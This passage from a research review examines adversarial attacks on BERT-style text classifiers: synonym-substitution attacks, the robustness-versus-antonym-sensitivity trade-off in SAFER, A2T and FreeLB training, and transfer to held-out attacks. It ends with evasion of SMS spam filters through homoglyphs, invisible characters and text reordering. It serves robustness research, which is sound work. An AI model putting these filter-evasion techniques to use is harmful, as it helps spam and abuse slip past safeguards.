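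Other researchers got less favourable results when they asked more pointed questions. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that people may call two long texts similar because only a few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and a genetic-algorithm attack averaged 2.70. In one of TextFooler's edits, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This was counted as a successful attack because BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, but a human reader's judgement might well switch too.

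Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Much of BERT's apparent instability thus came from edits that people did not accept as paraphrases. From 9,595 film-review sentences, the original attack produced 7,382 examples and the stricter one only 825. Adding the original attack's examples to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on normal text, while adding the stricter attack's examples slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

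A change of meaning need not change the label, though. If "The acting is superb" becomes "The acting is adequate and superb", the meaning changes but the review remains positive. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) therefore asked people to label the sentiment of short Yelp reviews, 50 for each attack, without showing them the originals. For unedited reviews, 86% of answers matched the original sentiment. For TextFooler's edits, 69% matched and 21% gave the opposite, while the remaining raters could not tell. For TYC, an attack that moves embeddings and then looks for the nearest real words, answers were split almost evenly among the original sentiment, the opposite and "cannot tell". Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, and that the resulting examples may be of little use for adversarial training.

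The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had 378 people judge over 3,000 original and edited reviews of up to 50 words, with edits from nine attacks. Participants gave 28.1% of the edited texts a label other than the original one. They also mislabelled 11.2% of the unedited texts, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.1%. Results varied widely between attacks.

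Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined individual word swaps instead of whole texts. They showed raters each swap with the words around it and asked whether it preserved the meaning. The table compares the two studies. The last column gives the share of swaps with an average rating above "somewhat agree".

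| Attack | Edited texts with the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Single swaps that keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 7% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 3% |

The attacks rank in the same order in both studies, with BERT-Attack and BAE, which take their words from a masked language model, at the bottom. Readers of BAE's output matched the original label barely more often than chance. Readers of TextFooler's output matched it not significantly less often than readers of unedited text, although few of TextFooler's swaps preserve the exact meaning. Its edits therefore keep the sentiment label much more often than one would expect from the ratings of meaning. The match rate is also higher than the 69% that Xu and colleagues found, partly because their raters could answer "cannot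 tell", whereas those of Dyrmishi and colleagues had to choose positive or negative.

Hauser and colleagues also estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. Most attacks change several words, and the estimate counts an attack as preserving the meaning only if every swap passes. With a pass rate of 24%, three swaps would all pass in only 1.4% of cases. The calculation treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they are not, and it does not estimate how often the label changes.

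Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, automatically checked 26,600 word swaps PWWS made in news items. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the word had in its sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". The check relies on WordNet and on software that predicts the intended sense, so it will reject some acceptable swaps. Such errors are also less likely to change a news item's topic than a text's sentiment, since an item about football is still about sport after an awkward replacement.

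These studies all examine edits that fooled a model. In adversarial training, the model learns from the same kind of edit with the original label, and the search for these edits favours the bad entries in a list of candidate edits.

An experiment on CLIP shows how training for stability can reduce accuracy. CLIP is a pair of networks that convert pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. It classifies a picture by finding the best match among captions such as "a photo of a cat". In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained the caption network to give nearly the same output after an attacker changed one character. When the attacker could choose any character, CLIP's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. When the researchers barred edits that create a new English word, most of this loss disappeared, and the network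 still became more robust to altered text. The likely reason is that changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and a network that learns to treat those captions alike can no longer distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of cars.

### Whether opposites look like synonyms

Synonym lists are especially risky if they contain antonyms. Antonyms often lie close together in ordinary word embeddings, as "good" and "bad" did in Miyato and colleagues' model. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives "hot" and "cold" as another example.

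The standard correction is counter-fitting, which *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced. It adjusts already trained word embeddings, using a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. This takes less than two minutes on a laptop, but it depends on the dictionary. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings.

Lists of substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings contain many unsuitable words but hardly any direct opposites. For words that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee found no WordNet antonyms among the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space. BERT's 30 best guesses for the same positions contained an antonym in fewer than one case in ten. A threshold on similarity in the counter-fitted space separated synonyms from antonyms with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance,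 but scored only 0.63 at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one. Chen and colleagues describe their lists as neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, with a similarity of at least 0.8. Without counter-fitting, such lists could include antonyms.

Comparing whole sentences adds little protection. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item and measured the similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the network that TextFooler uses for its sentence check. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. The similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher even when the replacements were random common words, and attacks often set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that any attack that uses a second model to check its edits may fool that model too.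 The encoder gives a higher similarity score to a text with a single antonym swapped in than to a faithful paraphrase with many new words, which is the misalignment that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

### Invariance beyond the synonym list

The argument about radii does not transfer directly to lists of words. A radius large enough to include a distant paraphrase also includes everything nearer, whereas a list can include "superb" and leave out "dreadful". If no entry on any list changes the label, a perfect classifier fully meets the training objective because it keeps its answer for every listed synonym, and it still changes its answer when an antonym reverses the meaning. Being stable for listed words does not force a classifier to be stable for unlisted ones.

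Training on synonyms can therefore increase obstinate errors only if the synonym lists contain words that change the label, or if the classifier learns an invariance that extends beyond the listed words.

On digits, harmful invariance extended further beyond the training limit than useful robustness did. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network against changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. Its accuracy under a standard attack was only 6% at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, so the useful robustness stopped near the limit. Yet the network missed more label-changing edits at 0.3 and above than an ordinary network did.

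The artificial task with the two numbers suggests how this could happen on text. Suppose that most hypotheses containing "not" in some inference dataset are contradictions. A classifier that relies on this word alone will be right on most of those pairs, and no TextFooler edit can change its answer because TextFooler never replaces "not". Now take the premise "The shop is closed" and the hypothesis "The shop is not closed", which contradict each other. Replacing "closed" with "open" in the hypothesis makes it true, but the classifier still predicts a contradiction. This can happen even if "open" is not on any synonym list.

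Nobody has shown that synonym training causes text classifiers to learn such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that antonym attacks succeeded more often after SAFER's training but hardly changed after A2T's, so invariance to synonyms does not always spread to antonyms. The increase after SAFER could also come from antonyms wrongly included in the training lists. An experiment could separate the two explanations by attacking only with antonyms that appear on none of the lists. If the SAFER-trained model still missed more of them than a model trained without synonym substitutions, its invariance would have spread beyond the listed words.

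## The trade-off measured on text classifiers

Chen and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this trade-off on text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER's random synonym substitution for 15 epochs, ran a synonym attack and an antonym attack after each epoch, and averaged the results over three runs.

### SAFER under synonym and antonym attacks

The synonym attack searches the way TextFooler does and may replace any number of words. It draws its replacements from the same lists that training used, which gives SAFER an advantage. The antonym attack replaces one word in either sentence of a pair.

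Each arrow in the table goes from ordinary training to SAFER training. MNLI has a "matched" test set, with the same kinds of text as the training data, and a "mismatched" test set, with other kinds. MRPC is a small set of sentence pairs from news stories, and the classifier labels each pair as a paraphrase or not.

| Dataset and model | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success | Clean accuracy |
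|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched, BERT | 36.6% → 10.6% | 57.5% → 63.3% | 84.0% → 83.8% |
| MNLI matched, RoBERTa | 30.9% → 10.0% | 55.9% → 67.2% | 87.7% → 86.2% |
| MNLI mismatched, BERT | 41.2% → 12.6% | 58.6% → 65.1% | 84.3% → 83.7% |
| MNLI mismatched, RoBERTa | 34.6% → 11.1% | 57.7% → 69.5% | 87.5% → 86.3% |
| Quora pairs, BERT | 21.2% → 4.8% | 44.9% → 50.1% | 90.8% → 90.9% |
| Quora pairs, RoBERTa | 18.9% → 4.9% | 40.5% → 46.1% | 91.2% → 91.3% |
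| SNLI, BERT | 27.5% → 4.2% | 69.9% → 72.1% | 90.8% → 90.0% |
| MRPC, BERT | 8.2% → 3.2% | 67.8% → 77.2% | 85.4% → 85.6% |

The antonym attack's success rate rose by 2 to 12 points. Every rise is at least twice the standard deviation over the three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The MRPC result is the least certain, because the runs with SAFER had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

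Most of the antonym errors occur even without SAFER. The attack already succeeded on 41% to 70% of the pairs with ordinary training, and SAFER increased those rates by 3% to 21% of their original value.

The antonym attack's success rate does not rise in proportion to the fall in the synonym attack's success rate. On SNLI, SAFER cut the synonym rate by 23 points, and the antonym rate rose by 2. On MRPC, it cut the synonym rate by 5 points, and the antonym rate rose by 9. The two rates also can't be combined into one error rate, because the antonym attack leaves out neutral pairs on MNLI and non-duplicates on Quora.

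Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of the change. On Quora pairs it shifted by at most 0.1 points for both models, while antonym errors rose by more than 5 points. Chen and colleagues write that SAFER does not sacrifice performance on the original examples. This holds for the two paraphrase datasets, but RoBERTa lost 1.6 points on matched MNLI and BERT lost 0.8 on SNLI.

RoBERTa's antonym rate rose about twice as much as BERT's on MNLI. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be due to dynamic masking, which hides different words each time RoBERTa processes a text during its initial training. But the two models' rates rose almost equally on Quora pairs, by 5.2 and 5.6 points, so the initial training alone probably doesn't explain the difference on MNLI.

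They also looked at the vectors from which RoBERTa computes its label, for 500 MNLI pairs and their edited versions. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors for the antonym versions lay fairly close to those for the originals after both ordinary training and SAFER. This fits the high antonym rates of both models, but such a projection distorts distances too much to explain the 11-point difference between them.

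### Batch size and length of training

As SAFER training went on, the synonym attack succeeded less often and the antonym attack more often. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with mini-batches of 8, 16 and 32 examples. On both MNLI and Quora pairs, smaller batches made the models more resistant to the synonym attack and more vulnerable to the antonym attack. They also lowered clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained with small batches may overfit to the synonym edits. Another possible cause is the extra training, since a batch size of 8 gives four times as many parameter updates per epoch as a batch size of 32.

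The length of training also complicates the comparison with ordinary models. Chen and colleagues plot a separate result for each of SAFER's 15 epochs but show the ordinary models only as a horizontal line, and they don't say how long those models trained. They trained their own method, which uses both synonyms and antonyms, for two or three epochs, a common length for fine-tuning BERT. If the ordinary models trained for a similarly short time, some of SAFER's increase in antonym errors might come from the extra epochs and not from the synonyms. Training an ordinary model for 15 epochs with the same batch size would show how much of the increase comes from longer training.

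### A2T in the same experiments

Chen and colleagues also tested A2T, the adversarial training method of Yoo and Qi, on MNLI and Quora pairs. In the table, each arrow points from the result with ordinary training to the result with A2T.

| Dataset and model | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched, BERT | 36.6% → 21.7% | 57.5% → 56.5% |
| MNLI matched, RoBERTa | 30.9% → 19.8% | 55.9% → 56.8% |
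| MNLI mismatched, BERT | 41.2% → 24.8% | 58.6% → 57.9% |
| MNLI mismatched, RoBERTa | 34.6% → 21.1% | 57.7% → 58.2% |
| Quora pairs, BERT | 21.2% → 14.7% | 44.9% → 36.3% |
| Quora pairs, RoBERTa | 18.9% → 13.0% | 40.5% → 42.4% |

With A2T, antonym errors fell slightly for BERT on MNLI and rose slightly for RoBERTa. The only large change was a fall of almost 9 points for BERT on Quora pairs. Chen and colleagues average most of their other results over three runs, but they give no standard deviations for A2T. The antonym error rates of SAFER models on MNLI varied by about 2 points between runs. If A2T models vary as much, the changes of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance.

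These results don't support the paper's general conclusion that more robustness to synonyms means more vulnerability to antonyms. On matched MNLI, A2T lowered the synonym attack's success rate against BERT by 15 points without raising the antonym attack's rate. On their project page, Chen and colleagues write that the SAFER results "prove" their hypothesis and that both A2T and SAFER have worse robustness to antonyms. A2T is less robust to antonyms than the training method they propose, but not less robust than ordinary training.

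A2T may avoid the problem because it changes the training data much less. It edits only about a sixth of its examples and replaces at most 10% of the words in each, while SAFER replaces words at random throughout every text. A2T also uses stricter synonym lists. Another possible reason is that A2T adds less robustness. It prevented about 40% of the successful synonym attacks on BERT with matched MNLI, compared with SAFER's 71%, and antonym errors might increase only at higher levels of robustness. This is hard to judge from the published figures because the starting points differ. An experiment could test it by varying the share of edited texts in both methods and comparing models with the same resistance to synonym attacks.

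### Negation

Chen and colleagues also ran their negation attack on the SAFER models. On Quora pairs, the attack succeeded more often as the models became more resistant to synonym substitutions. On MNLI, they found no significant trade-off for either model.

If SAFER's lists contained antonyms, training on them would teach a model to ignore antonyms. It would not directly teach the model to ignore an added "not", because SAFER replaces words but never inserts them. On MNLI, antonym errors rose and negation errors did not, which fits this explanation. The Quora results fit less well because negation errors rose there. This suggests that the model had become less sensitive to changes of meaning in general, including changes it could not have met in training.

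Tasks also differ in how well the word "not" alone predicts the label. If negated hypotheses in MNLI are often contradictions, a classifier can use "not" as a sign of contradiction. It would then often switch correctly from entailment to contradiction when the attack adds a negation, without interpreting the sentence. Two Quora questions can both contain "not" and still be duplicates, so the word is less predictive there. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

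The toxicity tests were dropped, so all the datasets in these experiments consist of sentence pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of attack may not show the same trade-off.

### Antonym swaps that keep the label

Some of the antonym attack's recorded successes are swaps that do not change the correct label, so the classifier was right to keep its answer. The attack's search makes these cases more common because it tries one antonym after another until the prediction stays the same, and a swap that does not affect the relation between the two sentences is one of the easiest ways to get that result.

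This also matters for the comparison between training methods. A more robust model should ignore irrelevant changes more often, and the antonym attack would count that improvement as an error. In a simplified case with one antonym swap per pair, the measured success rate is

q · m + (1 − q) · s

where q is the share of swaps that really change the label, m is the share of those that the model misses, and s is the share of harmless swaps after which it correctly keeps its answer. Only an increase in m makes the model worse.

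If 80% of the swaps change the label, harmless swaps alone could explain RoBERTa's rise of 11.3 points on matched MNLI only if s rose by 11.3 / 0.2, or about 56 points. The ordinary model would then have wrongly changed its answer on more than half of the harmless swaps. That is implausible, because the synonym attack changed the model's answer on only 31% of pairs even though it could replace any number of words. If only half of the swaps change the label, s would have to rise by 23 points, which is possible. For BERT's rise of 5.9 points, s would have to rise by 29 points in the first case and 12 in the second.

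So the explanation depends on q, which Chen and colleagues don't report. Having people label a few hundred of the successful swaps, without seeing the original prediction, would give a good estimate of how many were real errors.

The synonym attack has the opposite weakness, because its edits can change a sentence's meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, "continued to operate motor vehicles" becomes "incessant to operate motor vehicles", and BERT's prediction changes from entailment to neutral. The edited sentence is ungrammatical, though a reader can guess what it should mean. Chen and colleagues also mention that "race" can become "competition" in "the whole race of human kind". Some of SAFER's apparent gain may therefore come from keeping the original prediction for sentences whose meaning has changed.

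### SAFER's training without its vote

Chen and colleagues describe SAFER's training step but don't say whether they also used the majority vote when testing the models. Ye and colleagues base their certificates on that vote.

The paper's attacks probably didn't use the vote over 5,000 copies of each edit, because it would take too much computation. An attack that tries 50 edits of one sentence pair would need 250,000 classifications, and the attacks ran after each of 15 epochs. Without the vote, the models have no certificate, so the paper's term "certified robust training" could easily mislead readers.

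Voting could make antonym errors more or less common. Each copy has words replaced with others from their lists, so a decisive word like "sameness" may disappear from many copies. If its list overlaps with the list for "difference", the copies of the original and the edited question will look alike, and the vote will barely change. If the lists don't overlap, the copies may keep enough of the new meaning to change the result. A test of the complete method would have to run the antonym attack against the vote.

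### An earlier test with human-made edits

*CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) reported a smaller experiment on this trade-off a year before Chen and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of it on text. Wang, Ding and colleagues trained models with FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings during training, and tested them on TextFooler's adversarial examples and on a contrast set, in which people had slightly edited test examples to change the correct label. People also provided the new labels, so the contrast-set test doesn't depend on a dictionary of antonyms.

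The arrows in the table lead from ordinary training to FreeLB, and higher accuracy is better in both columns.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy on TextFooler's examples | Accuracy on the contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 88.7% → 91.9% | 89.8% → 87.7% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 93.9% → 95.2% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| SNLI, BERT | 48.6% → 56.1% | 73.0% → 71.4% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 55.1% → 58.1% | 75.2% → 74.6% |

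FreeLB improved every result on TextFooler's examples but worsened every result on the contrast sets. Accuracy on TextFooler's examples is much higher here than in most studies because the models were tested on a fixed collection, not on new examples found by attacking each model.

The losses on the contrast sets are small, from 0.4 to 2.1 points, and Wang and colleagues give no standard deviations. The way they chose the ordinary models may also have exaggerated the losses. The contrast-set results for those models are identical to results later in the paper, where they say they trained each model with several learning rates and chose the best result on the contrast set itself. They don't say whether they chose the FreeLB models the same way. If they didn't, the selection alone could account for a difference of a point or two.

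Wang and colleagues also looked at reviews that the ordinary BERT model classified correctly and the FreeLB model did not. One reviewer remembers the Muppets fondly and lists things to enjoy, but says the film made him dizzy and that he would not recommend it to knowledgeable adults. The FreeLB model labelled the review positive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the few negative phrases as noise among the many positive ones. This is a plausible account of how perturbing embeddings during training could cause obstinate errors, since it trains the model to keep its answer when a few words shift. But they chose the example because the FreeLB model had failed on it, so it can't show how often this happens.

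FreeLB and A2T both use adversarial training, but only FreeLB shows a loss in every comparison. The tests also differ, because contrast sets can include longer and more varied edits than swapping one word for its antonym. Nobody has run both methods on the same edited texts.

### Interval-trained networks on negation and sarcasm

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that stability under word swaps is too narrow a definition of robustness for language. The usual definition, which Bouri and Saoud still used in 2025, requires a classifier to give the original label after every permitted edit, so it does not cover edits that reverse the meaning.

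La Malfa and Kwiatkowska start instead from a linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence, which generates new texts with their own correct labels. If p is the model's accuracy on the task and p′ its accuracy on the new texts, the model is robust to the rule when

E[p′] ≥ p − τ

for a small tolerance τ. A model that never changes its answer does badly on this measure whenever the rule changes the label.

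They tested whether interval bound propagation helps with such texts. For each setting, they trained 20 networks with interval bounds and 20 without to classify film reviews from SST-2. Each network had three layers and about 40,000 parameters. The tests covered negation, sentences that mix praise and criticism, and sarcasm. Templates produced some of the test sentences, such as "This horror movie is not very boring", which is labelled positive. Others came from an existing collection of difficult sentences. The table shows accuracy, with arrows from ordinary to interval training.

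| Test and network | Templates | Collected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 40.3% → 42.5% | 63.0% → 61.5% |
| Negation, convolutional | 37.5% → 47.2% | 45.5% → 43.2% |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 47.1% → 28.2% | 69.8% → 70.7% |
| Mixed sentiment, convolutional | 47.6% → 44.9% | 55.1% → 55.1% |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 51.4% → 44.1% | 71.3% → 52.2% |
| Sarcasm, convolutional | 48.0% → 16.5% | 30.7% → 15.9% |

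With interval training, most results stayed about the same or got worse. The fully connected network lost 19 points on mixed-sentiment templates and on collected sarcastic sentences, both statistically significant drops. The clear exception was the convolutional network on negation templates, which improved significantly. But it only reached 47%, or 50% with narrower intervals, about what guessing would give on two equally common labels. The ordinary network scored below that level, presumably because it labelled "not boring" as negative because of the word "boring". A network that gave less weight to "boring" would move closer to 50% without handling the negation any better.

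The sarcasm results for convolutional networks vary too much to interpret. With narrower intervals, the 20 networks averaged 63.5% accuracy on the templates, with a standard deviation of 39.6 points.

This is weak evidence about certified training on synonym lists. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska let each coordinate of an embedding vary by 0.001 or 0.01, in a space with a diameter of about 3.2, instead of building boxes around synonyms. Boxes that small probably contain few or no other words, so the networks hardly learned to treat different words alike. The tests also measured accuracy on difficult sentences without checking whether a prediction changed after an edit. A wrong answer need not be an obstinate error, since the network may have been wrong about the unedited version too.

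The choice of network made a larger difference than interval training. BERT with ordinary fine-tuning reached 79.3% on the negation templates and 85.5% on the collected negations. On normal SST-2 reviews it reached 90%, no better than the small networks. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska attribute the difference mainly to BERT's initial training on large amounts of text. As evidence, they cite a deep LSTM they trained without this step, which also reached 90% on normal reviews but only 57.9% on negation.

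Adding difficult examples to the training data helped some of the small networks. In one comparison of 30 networks with and without extra negation examples, accuracy on unseen negated sentences rose from 49.2% to 54.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.4%. Training for sensitivity to meaning can therefore also reduce clean accuracy, at least in networks of this size.

### Measurements on newer models

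Nobody appears to have published a replication of the SAFER and A2T comparison, so the evidence for the trade-off with synonym training still comes from one research group and two models, released in 2018 and 2019. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* repeats Chen and colleagues' result as a finding about adversarial training, without mentioning that A2T showed no consistent rise.

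Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained far larger classifiers adversarially, but they designed their attacks to keep the label, so their results can't show whether those classifiers became worse at detecting edits that change the label.

Tests of general-purpose language models measure how well they handle opposites but do not compare adversarially trained versions with ordinary ones. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) asked models for an antonym or synonym of words that are common in SNLI, and some answers were unrelated to the given word. When the models had to decide whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, they did far worse than earlier encoder models (the family that includes BERT) fine-tuned for the task. Rewording the instructions did not meaningfully improve results overall, although one version that used negation worked better for the models with 2.7 and 6 billion parameters.

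These models are small and old by 2026 standards, but *How Language Models Process Negation* reports that newer ones still have trouble with negation. The models in both studies had no training against synonym attacks, so a newer classifier may also make these errors before that training begins. As with BERT, an experiment would have to subtract them before attributing any obstinate errors to the defence.

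## Whether the gains carry over to other attacks

A few more obstinate errors might be acceptable if adversarial training reliably prevented fickle ones, even when an attacker uses a different attack from the one developers trained on. To check this, researchers test defences with held-out attacks, which are not used in training. These may search for the same edits in a new way, take replacement words from another source, change characters, insert whole sentences or reword the text. All are meant to keep the correct label, though some often fail to.

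### A new search for the same edits

The smallest change to an attack is to keep the same allowed edits but search through them differently. In the typo experiments of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues on SST, adversarial training with HotFlip raised accuracy by 38 points under HotFlip itself, but by only 16 when they tried every allowed typo. More than half of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to HotFlip's search.

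Howe and colleagues trained models against GCG, an attack that appends ten optimised tokens, then ran it for twice as many iterations as in training. Models of every size kept most of their gains in robustness. In the Pythia family, larger models started out more robust and remained so throughout training, while robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5.

### Other word substitutions

Yoo and Qi ran four published attacks on the models they trained with A2T, a method that trains on swaps of close synonyms. TextFooler allows looser synonyms and more changes than A2T's own attack, while BAE, PWWS and PSO take their replacement words from other sources. PSO uses HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units. Each arrow in the table points from the attack's success rate after ordinary training to its rate after A2T.

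| Attack and model | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 95.2% → 82.4% | 94.4% → 91.0% | 74.5% → 68.7% | 96.7% → 91.4% |
| BAE, BERT | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| BAE, RoBERTa | 65.5% → 56.8% | 56.4% → 54.7% | 44.4% → 38.0% | 75.6% → 76.0% |
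| PWWS, BERT | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 96.6% → 84.4% | 83.8% → 81.9% | 77.9% → 73.1% | 98.2% → 97.1% |
| PSO, BERT | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| PSO, RoBERTa | 34.8% → 12.9% | 88.0% → 81.6% | 35.7% → 21.6% | 90.6% → 85.3% |

The success rate fell in 30 of the 32 cases. It rose by 2 points for TextFooler against BERT on Yelp and by 0.4 points for BAE against RoBERTa on SNLI. In eight other cases, all on MR and SNLI, it fell by less than 2 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 attacked texts.

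The gains were largest on IMDB, at 9 to 27 points, but TextFooler and PWWS still succeeded there on about two thirds of the reviews against BERT and more than four fifths against RoBERTa. On SNLI, A2T's own attack now succeeded against BERT only 15.6% of the time, but TextFooler still succeeded 92.2% of the time. The model had learned to withstand the replacement of a few words with close synonyms, while TextFooler could replace more words and use looser synonyms.

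A shared source of words doesn't guarantee good transfer. PSO draws its words from a different database than A2T, but its success rate fell the most on IMDB and Yelp. PSO was already fairly weak on those longer texts, perhaps because its search has too many positions to explore. On MR and SNLI, where it had succeeded on more than 80% of texts, the rate fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

Weak attacks aren't always easier to stop, though. BAE was the weakest of the four attacks on MR and SNLI, yet A2T barely affected its success there. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that many of BAE's edits change the correct label, which may be one reason. A classifier may be right to change its answer after such an edit, and a defence shouldn't prevent that.

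The A2T and A2T-MLM attacks differ only in where they get replacement words, so comparing them isolates the effect of that source. On IMDB, training BERT with A2T lowered the success rate of A2T-MLM from 76.6% to 61.7%, about half the drop for the A2T attack. On SNLI, it lowered the rate from 77.9% to 76.7%, compared with a drop of 38 points for the A2T attack.

Some of the robustness that carries over to held-out attacks may come simply from training on more varied texts, which doesn't require adversarial examples. As a second control besides back-translation, Yoo and Qi used SSMBA, which hides some words of a training text and has a language model fill the gaps, without checking whether the new text fools the classifier. Against the A2T-MLM attack on IMDB, SSMBA lowered the success rate to 59.6% for BERT and 57.0% for RoBERTa, while A2T lowered it to 61.7% and 69.8%. On the other datasets,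 A2T did slightly better than SSMBA or about as well.

Training against one attack can also make another more successful. After BERT was trained with A2T-MLM, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%, and PWWS's rose from 67.9% to 72.2%. Against BAE, which also uses a masked language model, A2T-MLM gave better protection than A2T in seven of eight cases. But BAE and A2T-MLM both often change the meaning of the text, so some of that protection may consist of obstinate errors, where the model keeps its prediction even though the correct label has changed.

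### Replayed examples and fresh attacks

All results in the table above come from new attacks run against the model being tested. Yoo and Qi also ran a replay test, in which they gave the A2T model 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT model. The table below compares the two tests for TextFooler.

| Dataset | Replay: A2T model correct | Fresh attack succeeds, ordinary model | Fresh attack succeeds, A2T model |
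|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| MR | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On IMDB, a fresh attack still turns two thirds of the A2T model's correct answers into wrong ones, although the replay test suggests that A2T has nearly solved the problem. The results of the two tests differ even more on Yelp, where the A2T model labelled 87.2% of the old examples correctly, but TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against it than against the ordinary model.

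The replay test makes a defence look better than it is because an attack stops at the first edit that flips the prediction, so most of its examples lie just past the decision threshold of the model it was run against. Suppose the ordinary model gives a positive review a 52% chance of being positive after three swaps and 48% after the fourth, where the attack stops. A model whose estimates are 5 points higher would still label that text correctly, with 53%, but one more swap chosen for this model might be enough to make it mislabel the text too.

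The ordinary model scores 0% in the replay test because the test contains only examples that fooled it. Almost any other model will look better, with or without a defence. A fair control would be a second BERT model with ordinary training but a different random start. Yoo and Qi didn't report one, but Wang, Ding and colleagues' ordinarily trained BERT correctly classified 88.7% of a fixed collection of TextFooler's IMDB examples. The two collections differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of A2T's 94.0% may have little to do with adversarial training.

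Replaying texts that fooled another classifier is a reasonable test when attackers can't query the one they are targeting. Most published attacks assume that attackers can query it, and for those, only running the attack again on that classifier gives a meaningful success rate.

### Characters and encodings

Spam filters have to deal with altered characters as well as altered words. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, fine-tuned BERT on about 67,000 text messages and tested it on spam edited in nine ways. Six are visible to a reader: inserting a space, inserting a letter, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a character with a similar-looking one ("0" for "o"), and replacing a whole word. The six edits change only the 500 most common spam keywords and leave web addresses and phone numbers intact.

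The other three edits change how the text is encoded. One inserts invisible characters. Another replaces Latin letters with homoglyphs, which are characters from other scripts that look the same, such as the Cyrillic "а". The third stores the text in a different order and adds control characters that make a phone display it in the original order.

To test whether training on some edits protects against others, Salman and colleagues altered 10% of the spam messages in the training set using only two of the nine edits, inserted letters and invisible characters. They added the altered messages to the full training data and trained BERT again with the same settings. They trained a second model on all nine edits. The table shows how much of the altered spam each model detected.

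| Edit | Ordinary training | Trained on two edits | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter (used in both) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (used in both) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Inserted space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Similar-looking character | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
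| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues judge transfer by the gap between the last two columns. The gap is at most 2.3 points for the five held-out edits that they put in the same class as inserted letters, 4.0 points for reordering, and 19.8 points for homoglyphs. They conclude that robustness carries over almost completely within a class of edits but not to edits that work through the encoding.

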